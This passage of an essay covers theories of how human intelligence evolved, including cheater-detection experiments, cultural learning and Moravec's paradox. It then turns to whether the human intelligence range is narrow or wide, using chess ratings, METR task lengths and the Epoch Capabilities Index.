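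Wallace's puzzle remains even without the prejudice. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* notes that human intelligence seems to go far beyond the needs of life on the savannah, and proposes mate choice as part of the answer. Most other answers reject either Wallace's assumption that foraging takes little thought or his assumption that people have a natural talent for mathematics.

### A mind made of special-purpose parts

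The ancestral environment is the set of conditions, mostly those of foraging life, under which selection shaped human mental traits. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, argue that the mind contains hundreds of mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems in that environment, such as learning a grammar, avoiding incest and guessing what other people think. They call the ability to solve a fixed set of problems dedicated intelligence. For example, a desert ant that has wandered far in search of food can walk home in a straight line because it keeps track of the directions and distances it has covered, but this mechanism is useless for anything else. Improvisational intelligence, by contrast, is the ability to work out solutions to new problems.

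Evolutionary psychologists who favor special-purpose mechanisms argue that general methods have too many possibilities to consider. A planner with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion plans to compare. A mechanism with built-in assumptions about its problem can ignore nearly all of them. *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) adds that our ancestors' problems, such as avoiding predators and finding mates, were a tiny fraction of all possible problems, so natural selection could supply the right assumptions.

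The No Free Lunch theorem shows that a learner has to assume something, but it doesn't establish how narrow the assumptions must be. Expecting nearby things to go together, or causes to come before effects, helps with a wide range of problems. Cosmides and colleagues accept that people also have a few domain-general tools.

They also accept that people improvise. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that this became possible once evolution had combined enough special-purpose mechanisms with a system for tracking where each piece of information applies. Someone who learns that a root is safe after soaking must not conclude that it is safe raw, and someone who hears a story about a talking leopard must not expect to meet one. This is a plausible requirement for improvising, but it doesn't explain how a collection of narrow mechanisms comes up with a new idea. They themselves call the evolution of improvisation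 a profound puzzle.

### Looking for cheaters

The best-known evidence for one of these mechanisms comes from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, G, 7 and 8. Which cards do you need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other?

The answer is A and 8, because a number other than 7 behind the A, or an A behind the 8, would break the rule. Most people choose A and 7, or just A, but the 7 cannot refute the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind a 7. Sperber, Cara and Girotto report in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (1995) that only about 10 per cent of people choose correctly.

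Richard Griggs and James Cox published a much easier version in 1982. In it, you play a police officer enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stand for four people and show beer, Coke, 22 and 16. Most people see that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same as before.

Cosmides and colleagues attribute the difference to the evolution of exchange. Trading favours with people outside the family can evolve only if people can detect cheaters, who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. This theory predicts that people have a mechanism for detecting cheaters that works only when a rule is about an exchange. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference, because people do badly with the familiar rule "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice" but well with the unfamiliar rule "if you get a tattoo on your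 face, then I'll give you cassava root".

The cassava rule also shows how looking for cheaters differs from logic. If the rule is reversed to put the benefit second, it becomes "If you get a tattoo, you get cassava." Testing this rule logically means checking the person who got a tattoo and the person who got no cassava, but catching a cheater means checking the person who got cassava and the person without a tattoo. When Cosmides and others tested rules in this order, people chose the cards that would reveal cheaters.

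In a newer experiment, Cosmides and colleagues told students about a tribe whose law required anyone going out at night to tie a small piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. Other students read versions in which the law applied to staying home at night or to taking out the garbage. Twenty-five students read each version. Of the three activities, only going out is a benefit to most students.

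| Rule | People who chose the right cards |
|---|---|
| Descriptive rules, such as the one about cereal | 5–30% |
| Exchange rules that someone could cheat on | 65–80% |
| Red rock for going out at night | 80% |
| Red rock for staying home | 52% |
| Red rock for taking out the garbage | 44% |
| Red rock as protection when taking out dangerous garbage | 72% |

The theory predicts the gap between going out and staying home, but that gap is only seven students. Even the ordinary garbage rule did better than descriptive rules usually do, so something other than cheating must help too. The high score for dangerous garbage fits the proposal that people have a separate mechanism for checking precautions. In 2002 Valerie Stone and colleagues described a patient with brain damage who reasoned much worse about exchanges than about precautions, which also suggests separate mechanisms, though the evidence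 comes from only one patient.

Sperber and colleagues doubt that the task tests reasoning the way psychologists had assumed. In their account, people work out what a rule would lead them to expect, starting with whatever comes to mind most easily, and stop once the rule seems to have a point. They then choose the cards that bear on that expectation. "If there is an A, there is a 7" brings to mind a card with both, so people choose A and 7. The drinking rule brings to mind a 16-year-old with a beer. Sperber and colleagues predicted that a suitable context would produce correct answers on any subject, and report four experiments that support the prediction.

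They also point out that the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for someone breaking it, whereas people given the letters and numbers have to find out whether a rule is true. About 60 per cent of people solve even an abstract version if the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 7 on the other". The correct cards are then A and 7, the two that the rule mentions.

Choosing only the A is also more reasonable than it looks. Suppose the A and the 8 each have an independent, even chance of refuting the rule. Someone who turns over only the A will be wrong when the A fits the rule and the 8 does not, which happens a quarter of the time. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, reply to Sperber and colleagues that people choose the cards they expect to be most informative. For example, it makes sense to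 test whether all ravens are black by looking at ravens, because searching through everything that isn't black would be hopeless.

Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001), in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos*, found that changing the context could produce either pattern of choices for the same rule, whether people were testing the rule or looking for violations. The red rock experiment does not rule out their explanation, because someone who goes out without the rock is worth catching, while staying at home without it hardly seems to matter. In later experiments by Cosmides and colleagues, people mostly stopped looking for violations that would have been accidents. This is better evidence for cheater detection, but deliberate violations are also more worth knowing about than accidental ones.

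The task probably cannot show whether people have a mechanism for catching cheaters or a broader skill at understanding a rule's purpose. But it does show that people don't apply one logical procedure equally well to every subject.

### General intelligence as a mechanism for new problems

In 2004 the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence evolved as a special-purpose mechanism for dealing with rare and unfamiliar problems. If lightning set fire to a tree near a camp, for example, people had no instinct for what to do, and those who could work it out were more likely to survive. He predicted that people with high IQs would be better at tasks that are new in evolutionary terms, such as school mathematics, but no better at old ones, such as making friends or finding a mate.

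Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan objected in 2006 that Kanazawa had confused an adaptation with the g factor. An adaptation is normally something everyone has, like a heart, whereas g describes how people differ. In 2011 Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested Kanazawa's prediction by giving people intelligence tests and several versions of Wason's task. People who scored high on the intelligence tests did better with arbitrary rules, as Kanazawa would expect, but they also did better with rules about exchanges and precautions, which should be evolutionarily old problems.

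The label is also doubtful. Fires, floods and droughts have little in common except that a given group may not have faced them before. A mechanism that helps with all of them is domain-general in the usual sense, even if it evolved because it helped with emergencies.

### Reasoning as a way to make a living

In reply to Wallace, Pinker (2010) argues in *The Cognitive Niche* that foraging is difficult. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats comes from organisms that have evolved defences against being eaten. Plants make poisons, and prey animals run, hide or grow armour. Predators evolve better weapons in response, over many generations. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, and the plants and animals they eat cannot evolve a defence that quickly. Pinker calls this way of living the cognitive niche, a term from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. It depends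 on cooperation and on reasoning about cause and effect, both of which are useful in almost any habitat.

He quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They burn old termite nest at the entrance, because it smokes heavily, and find the other entrances by watching where smoke comes out. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. He then laid the vine along the surface to show where to dig, and they found the armadillo on the first try. Wallace's comparison with wolves would not lead one to expect hunting like this.

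Louis Liebenberg, who studied trackers in the Kalahari, argued in his 1990 book *The Art of Tracking* that tracking could be the origin of science. A hunter can follow footprints one by one on soft ground, but on hard ground he finds only scattered signs, so he has to guess what the animal was doing, work out where it would have gone and look for tracks there. If he finds none, he has to revise his guess. Testing a prediction about an antelope uses the same logic as testing one about a planet, but a hunter finds out within hours whether he was right, and he has no use for proofs or exact measurement. Tracking therefore explains the beginnings of physics better than those of mathematics.

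Hunting also takes a long time to learn. In data from Hillard Kaplan that Pinker cites, hunter-gatherer men produce less food than they eat until they are 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays high until 45 and then declines gently until 65. In 2020 Jeremy Koster and colleagues analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places, and found that hunters also peaked, on average, between 30 and 35. Since hunters are usually strong and fast well before that age, knowledge probably accounts for much of the later improvement.

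Not all foraging skills need so many years. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe tested Hadza people in Tanzania on tasks such as archery and digging up tubers. They reported in 2002 that those who had spent years away at boarding school did about as well as those who had not. But the archery test did not involve finding and following animals, which may still require long experience.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

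In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that Pinker overestimates what individuals can figure out. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. The Netsilik survived there by sewing layered clothes from autumn caribou skins, building snow houses, heating them with seal fat because there were no trees, and spearing seals through breathing holes in the ice. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone could invent all this alone.

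Sir John Franklin's expedition came close to testing this. Two ships left Britain in 1845 with a large library and food for three years, and ice trapped them at King William Island. When food ran short, the men set off on foot, and all of them died in a place where the Netsilik had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress, hunt and drive dogs, and survived. The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin's men, because there were more than a hundred of them on land that supported only small groups, and scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had weakened them.

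A better case comes from the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who had lived in the Arctic all their lives. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears but did not know how to make them. Without these tools, they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in nearby streams. About forty years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew.

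Boyd and colleagues use mathematical models to show that copying others would not help a population if all it did was save people the effort of working things out. Suppose a good technique brings a benefit of 10 and the effort of working it out subtracts 4, so people who learn for themselves gain 6. Copiers avoid that effort, so they do better at first and become more common. But conditions change, and the more people copy, the more of them copy something out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers also gain 6 on average, which leaves the population no better off than before. Culture raises the average only if it also helps people produce better techniques, for example by letting each generation improve the bows it inherits.

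People can inherit a good technique without knowing why it works. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Someone who relied on their own experience might stop processing the root as soon as it tasted fine, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste are still harmful over the years.

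This may be why children copy so faithfully. In experiments that Boyd and colleagues describe, an adult opens a puzzle box using some steps that plainly do nothing. Children copy the useless steps, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out. The chimpanzees' method is more efficient, but leaving out steps that seem useless would be dangerous when preparing manioc.

In a 2019 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to move weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. Each person in a chain saw results from the one before. The wheels became faster along the chain, but people at the end understood the physics no better than people at the start. Critics such as the psychologist François Osiurak give individual reasoning a larger part. They argue that people need to understand how tools and materials work to copy a technique and improve it. In 2021, Jacob Harris, Boyd and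 Brian Wood questioned Hadza bow makers and found that the makers understood some but not all of a bow's mechanics.

The history of the Greenland kayak rudder suggests how reasoning and accident can combine to produce an invention. In the 1820s, hunters could not shoot from a kayak because it veered off course before they could aim. Jens Reimer reasoned that he could steady his by trailing a line behind it. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, as on European ships, but neither worked very well. Younger hunters copied the plate but were embarrassed by how crude theirs looked, so they hid them below the waterline, which happened to make them work.

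Some researchers go further and treat human cleverness mainly as a product of culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced mental abilities evolved because foragers increasingly depended on passing on knowledge. *Communication for collaborative computation* adds that people far surpass apes only at learning from others and inferring what others are thinking, and often do worse than apes on other cognitive tasks. The first claim is plausible. The second fits the results for toddlers, who were ahead of chimpanzees only on social tasks, but is hard to reconcile with the performance of human adults.

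### Moravec's paradox

If selection has refined some abilities for much longer than others, how easy a task feels may be a poor guide to how difficult it is. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He explained that people perceive and move well and without effort because these abilities have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it.

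Goldfeder and colleagues take this paradox as evidence that human intelligence is specialised for survival. Like their example of Magnus Carlsen, the paradox is weak evidence about how many things people can learn, though it does show that people have uneven abilities and misjudge them.

The paradox only partly describes how machines have progressed. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could have gone into a stranger's kitchen and made coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later proposed. But machines have since become good at recognising faces and understanding speech, which people do without effort. Research mathematics is as recent as chess and at least as hard for people, yet computers took decades longer to become any good at it.

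Training data may explain these exceptions better than evolution does. People have put billions of photographs and sentences online, but there is no comparable record of what a hand feels as it folds a shirt. The paradox also looks stronger than it is because people rarely discuss tasks that are hard for both humans and machines, or easy for both.

### From tracking to mathematics and spaceflight

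Pinker agrees with Moravec that people are not naturally good at abstract thought, which makes Wallace's puzzle smaller. In most times and places, people had exact ideas only of one, two and many, and estimated anything larger. People's untaught ideas about physics resemble medieval theory more than Newton's. Selection therefore did not have to give foragers a talent for mathematics, though we still need to explain how people can learn it at all.

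Pinker answers that people reuse old ways of thinking by analogy. They say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, but also that a light went from green to red and a meeting from three o'clock to four. Children seem to make such connections for themselves, since one asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using "behind" to mean "after". People also apply the logic of movement to possession. If something has moved from one place to another, it is no longer at the first, and if Michael has given Lisa a book, he no longer owns it. A variable in an equation has a value much as an object has a position, so a mind that can reason about places already has some of the reasoning it needs for algebra.

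People can do many more things by combining such abilities. Ten mechanisms can form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations in all. Most of these would be useless, but people can keep the useful ones by teaching them. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes the view that people can read and do mathematics largely because they grow up in surroundings that earlier generations organised for learning, and that this took only small changes to an ape-like mind. Writing, for example, is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has argued that learning to read retrains a part of the brain that evolved to recognise objects.

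Written arithmetic works in a similar way. Few people can multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, but on paper the problem becomes six single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a ten-year-old can manage. The child needs only a few memorised facts, eyesight and a steady hand to follow the method, which took centuries to develop. This competence is real and new, but the child could not have invented the method.

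Yudkowsky and Soares used the Moon landing to show how far ahead of chimpanzees humans are. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, using mathematics, metals and fuels that earlier generations had developed, and none of them could have built the rocket alone. People 50,000 years ago probably had minds much like ours, but they could not have built a bicycle. The Moon landing therefore shows what a large, literate society can do.

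The Moon landing is still evidence about individual minds, because no number of chimpanzees would have reached the Moon, however long they had. But if a slight improvement in learning from others was enough to make knowledge accumulate, a small difference between two minds could have led, after thousands of generations, to an enormous difference in what their descendants achieved. The difference between a termite stick and a Moon rocket is therefore a poor measure of the difference between a chimpanzee's mind and a person's.

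## How wide the human range is

Achievements such as the Moon landing may be a poor measure of the gap between two minds. An alternative is to compare the brains, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did. Because human brains are nearly identical, they concluded that the human range is a very small part of the scale and that a machine would cross it almost at once.

### Rocket cars with broken parts

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research project AI Impacts, thinks this reasoning is wrong. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) describes a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slowest may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. Repairing it takes an afternoon because it already contains nearly all the design work, whereas engineers took two centuries to get from the first cars to rocket cars. Someone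 who builds a car at home that matches the slowest one may therefore still be far from matching the fastest. Similarly, the most intelligent people may just have better copies of a design that everyone shares.

Her extreme case is a dead brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI matched the performance of a dead brain long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon match a living one.

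Grace also points to the harmful mutations that everyone carries. These would produce a range of intelligence whether the human brain was easy or hard to improve. The range therefore can't show how much work it would take to design a mind at the top, starting from one at the bottom.

Geneticists have linked intelligence test scores to hundreds of common gene variants, each with a tiny effect, so a typical low scorer is more like a car with many parts slightly out of adjustment than a broken one. Grace's argument still holds, because adjusting a finished engine is much easier than designing one. By the same reasoning, large differences between people don't show that machines will cross the human range slowly, any more than similar brains show that they will cross it quickly.

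### Ratios between human extremes

David Wechsler, who later designed the most widely used IQ test for adults, asked in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) whether human variability has a limit. He collected about ninety sets of measurements and compared the 2nd and the 999th person in each thousand, leaving out the very lowest and highest as unreliable. The higher value was 1.86 times the lower for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning task. Wechsler concluded that people differ less than most of us believe.

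The psychologist William Stephenson accepted the method in a 1936 review of the book, but thought Wechsler would have found larger ratios if he had looked further. On an intelligence test for students entering University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. Stephenson added that a test with more questions, given to a wider range of people, could raise the ratio into the hundreds, because the slowest people would still solve almost none. He thought the ratio depended entirely on what one takes to be "units of amount".

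A ratio is also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Wechsler gave 2.30 as the ratio for IQ, which would fit scores of 60 and 138. If psychologists had set the average at 200 instead of 100, the same two people would score 160 and 238, and the ratio would be 1.49. Body weight has a true zero, so the ratio between two people's weights is the same in pounds as in kilograms.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. That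 gap can't be expressed as a ratio because the lower score is 0, and a score of 0 doesn't mean an entrant has no mathematical ability.

Shockley's explanation of his result shows how Wechsler and AI Impacts could both be right. He suggested that publishing a paper takes several separate abilities, such as finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result, and that a scientist's output depends on the product of these abilities. Someone who is 50 per cent better at each of eight abilities would publish 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much, so modest differences in ability can produce very large differences in output. Wechsler himself thought that a genius was only slightly more able than other superior people but achieved far more.

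### How long machines took to pass people

Another way to measure the human range is to count the years machines took to cross it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when the first complete chess program apparently played at the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when a program called Rybka had a higher rating than any person had ever reached. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) provide similar estimates for those games.

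| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

The early dates are uncertain. Go programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and the chess rating for 1957 comes from a diagram that gives no source. But even if the dates are off by several years, these crossings took decades, much longer than Bostrom's "few moments". *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to time crossings on more tasks, which changed direction partly because developers test some programs only against experts.

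AI progress within a game could be very uneven. In the Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls that in 1997 the best Go program needed a head start of 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

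Programs crossed the human range much faster in some later cases. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's at classifying images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o model, released in May 2024, did better than about 11 per cent of the people on the programming contest site Codeforces. By February 2025 it reported that its o3 model did better than 99.8 per cent. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11.

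Driving has taken much longer, although people have built experimental self-driving cars since the 1980s. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This compares the cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show that the cars drive better than the best human drivers.

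The number of years depends on computing power and effort as well as on how wide the human range is. A chess program that checks every possibility needs about 35 times as much computing to look one turn further ahead, or about six times as much with standard shortcuts. If computers double in power every two years, one extra turn takes about five years even with the shortcuts. By 2024, companies were spending billions of dollars on AI and could increase the computing they used much faster than computers were improving. The programming result therefore doesn't show that the human range is narrower in programming than in chess.

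### Scott Alexander's attempt to reconcile the two pictures

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's diagram convincing until he saw Grace's data. He considered her point about mutations but thought it left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein.

He then suggested that brains might be so specialised for other work that most people play chess very inefficiently. He imagined a girl whose parents had locked her powerful computer so that it ran only the game Minecraft. When she needed a calculator, she built one out of Minecraft blocks, and it managed only a couple of operations per second. Likewise, a weak chess player might be close to the worst possible one, however impressive the brain is at other things. But self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst and the best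 human drivers, even though driving relies on sight and movement, which brains evolved to handle.

Another possibility was that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander thought this was true, but found it strange that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation, that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance of winning. Nobody timed computers as they crossed the human range in arithmetic, because even the first electronic computers were faster than any person.

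Alexander thought the best explanation of the data was that the human range really is enormous. He illustrated this with an invented scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a machine took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and continued at the same rate, it would need another seven and a half years to match the village idiot and 37 and a half more to match Einstein. He compared people to whales, which differ from one another in size by more than an elephant differs from a bacterium. He admitted that he found the idea shocking. Such a wide range also suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists, since evolution got from apes to people so quickly.

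Alexander's closest real measure was the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. He gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times versus three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 versus 2). Alexander did not know which comparison to use, and the brain measurements don't show which is right.

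### Chess in rating points and in odds

Chess ratings show the problem more clearly, because they have an exact meaning. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 10^(d/400) times as many points, with a draw counting as half a point for each. A player with a 400-point lead should therefore score 10 times as many. AI Impacts lists ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1,500 for an average player, 2,882 for the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his 2014 peak, and 3,558 for the best chess program in July 2020.

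| Comparison | Gap in rating points | Expected odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average player and beginner | 700 | 56 to 1 |
| Carlsen and average player | 1,382 | about 2,850 to 1 |
| Program and Carlsen | 676 | 49 to 1 |

At odds of 49 to 1, the program would score 98 points out of 100, for example with 96 wins and four draws. These odds are rough because human and program ratings come from separate lists. If the program's rating were 200 points too high or too low on the human scale, the true odds would be 15 to 1 or 155 to 1.

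The gap between Carlsen and an average player is about twice as large as either of the other gaps in rating points, and at least 50 times as large in odds. Odds multiply instead of adding, so they can't serve as distances on a line. To draw a line based on odds, we can give each player a playing strength, so that the odds between any two players are the ratio of their strengths. If the beginner's strength is 1, the average player's is 56, Carlsen's is about 160,000 and the program's is about 7.9 million.

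A third line could place players by the share of points they would win against an average player. The beginner would win about 1.7 per cent and Carlsen 99.96 per cent. The next table shows each player's position on each line, with the beginner at 0 and the program at 100.

| Scale | Beginner | Average player | Carlsen | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Playing strength | 0 | 0.0007 | 2 | 100 |
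| Score against an average player | 0 | 49 | 99.97 | 100 |

If the line shows playing strength, the beginner and Carlsen are almost at the same point, with nearly all the space to their right, as in Yudkowsky's diagram. If it shows the score against an average player, Carlsen is almost level with the program and far to the right of everyone else, roughly where Hofstadter wanted to put Einstein. All three lines use the same four ratings and put the players in the same order.

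### Why distances depend on the scale

An increasing transformation, which always gives a larger number a larger result, keeps points on a line in the same order. But most increasing transformations change the relative sizes of the gaps between points. The exceptions multiply every number by the same positive amount and then add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If three minds are at different points on a scale, a suitable increasing transformation can put the middle one as close as we like to either of the others.

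Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure can serve as the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress, because none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. A test score measures some trait imperfectly, and that trait is usually only related to what we care about. Loose links are enough to support a ranking, but the gaps between scores reflect the gaps in what we care about only if both links are almost exact. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 per cent better. Lewis makes the same objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number.

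He accepts that playing strength in games is a real scale of winning odds, with a true zero for a player who always loses. But he doubts that odds are the same as ability, even in chess. The best programs now never lose to people, so their odds of winning are infinite, yet we might hesitate to call them infinitely better. Much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

The odds of winning also depend on luck. The stronger player wins more reliably in tennis than the stronger team does in football, so the same difference in ability could produce very different odds. Most work has no opponent, and a programmer who beats a colleague in 999 contests out of 1,000 isn't 999 times better at programming.

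Lewis does accept that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger without being able to measure either. For example, he thinks the United States is clearly closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Yudkowsky's diagram could rest on a similar judgement, that the village idiot is closer to Einstein than to a chimpanzee. But such judgements work only when the answer is obvious, and Hofstadter disagreed with this one when he saw the diagram.

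### Time and money as units

Time is a familiar measure with a true zero. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, then estimates the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Lewis cites estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If ability is proportional to minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. If we count doublings instead, the upgrade was only 1.3, while getting from one minute to 293 took more than eight.

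Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks become harder for them. He could recall most of the multiplication table far faster than a child could work it out, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly. We wouldn't normally say that the student is thousands of times better at maths than the child. If Lewis is right, equal improvements in ability multiply the length of task someone can manage by the same factor, so ability is better measured in doublings of that length. But he allows that someone could insist that time is what matters and ability really does grow exponentially.

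He considers economic measures the least bad because they measure effects that people care about. But prices depend on more than ability. The winners in sport take most of the money even when they are only slightly better than the losers. A free chess program on an ordinary phone can beat Carlsen and everyone else who earns a living from the game.

A unit of this kind is still useful for practical questions. An employer who pays by the page can reasonably consider one typist twice as valuable as another who types half as fast. But that comparison applies only to typing and doesn't show how far apart the two typists' minds are.

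### Inborn ability and training

Most of these comparisons also mix ability with training. A chess beginner differs from Carlsen partly in talent, but also in practice. The untrained and trained results in the ImageNet comparison could even come from the same person before and after practice. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't say how much of the variation it describes comes from learning. Yudkowsky's diagram is about minds, so a fair test should compare people with the same opportunity to learn.

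Learning time is a better unit for that purpose. Wechsler's ratio for difficult learning was 3.81, and one of the two Argentine chess players mentioned earlier needed about eight times as many hours as the other to become a master. These ratios are much smaller than odds of 2,850 to 1. No chimpanzee has learned to play chess. By this measure, people are close together and chimpanzees are far away, which is probably the best support for Yudkowsky's spacing.

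But the comparison of chess players includes only people who became masters. Many others never would, however long they practised, and in that respect they are like chimpanzees. Nearly everyone can learn the rules of chess, though, and in that ability people differ much more from chimpanzees than from each other.

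## What AI test scores show beside human scores

Chess ratings compare people with programs at only one game. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models, cover many more abilities, and people have taken some of them. If all minds form a single order, one scale should fit the scores of models and people together. One scale comes close to fitting the models' scores alone.

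### How closely AI models line up

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, correlated only slightly more strongly (0.79) than benchmarks in different categories (0.68). These correlations are higher than those usually found between human mental tests, and roughly four times the average that Poirier and colleagues found for non-human animals.

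Factor analyses also find a strong general factor. Krakauer writes that a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance among 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.

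Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller first component, explaining about half the variance in a set of benchmarks from 2023 onwards. A second component is only borderline significant. Models that score highly on it are good at long tasks such as operating software, but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". GPT-5 was at the other end. Two models with the same general score can therefore have quite different strengths.

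### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ranking models by their average score doesn't work over long periods, because old models fail every question on new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

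score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and 95 per cent on one with a slope of 3, so steep benchmarks separate similar models better.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions are as close as possible to these scores. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. If a second model did better than an early model on one benchmark and worse than a recent model on another, the fit can put the recent model above the early one.

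The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI says that a gain from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Under the index's formula, both gains multiply a model's ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor. Treating them as equal is a convention, as it is with Elo ratings. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the task length that METR measures, so steady progress on the index would appear as exponential growth in task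 length.

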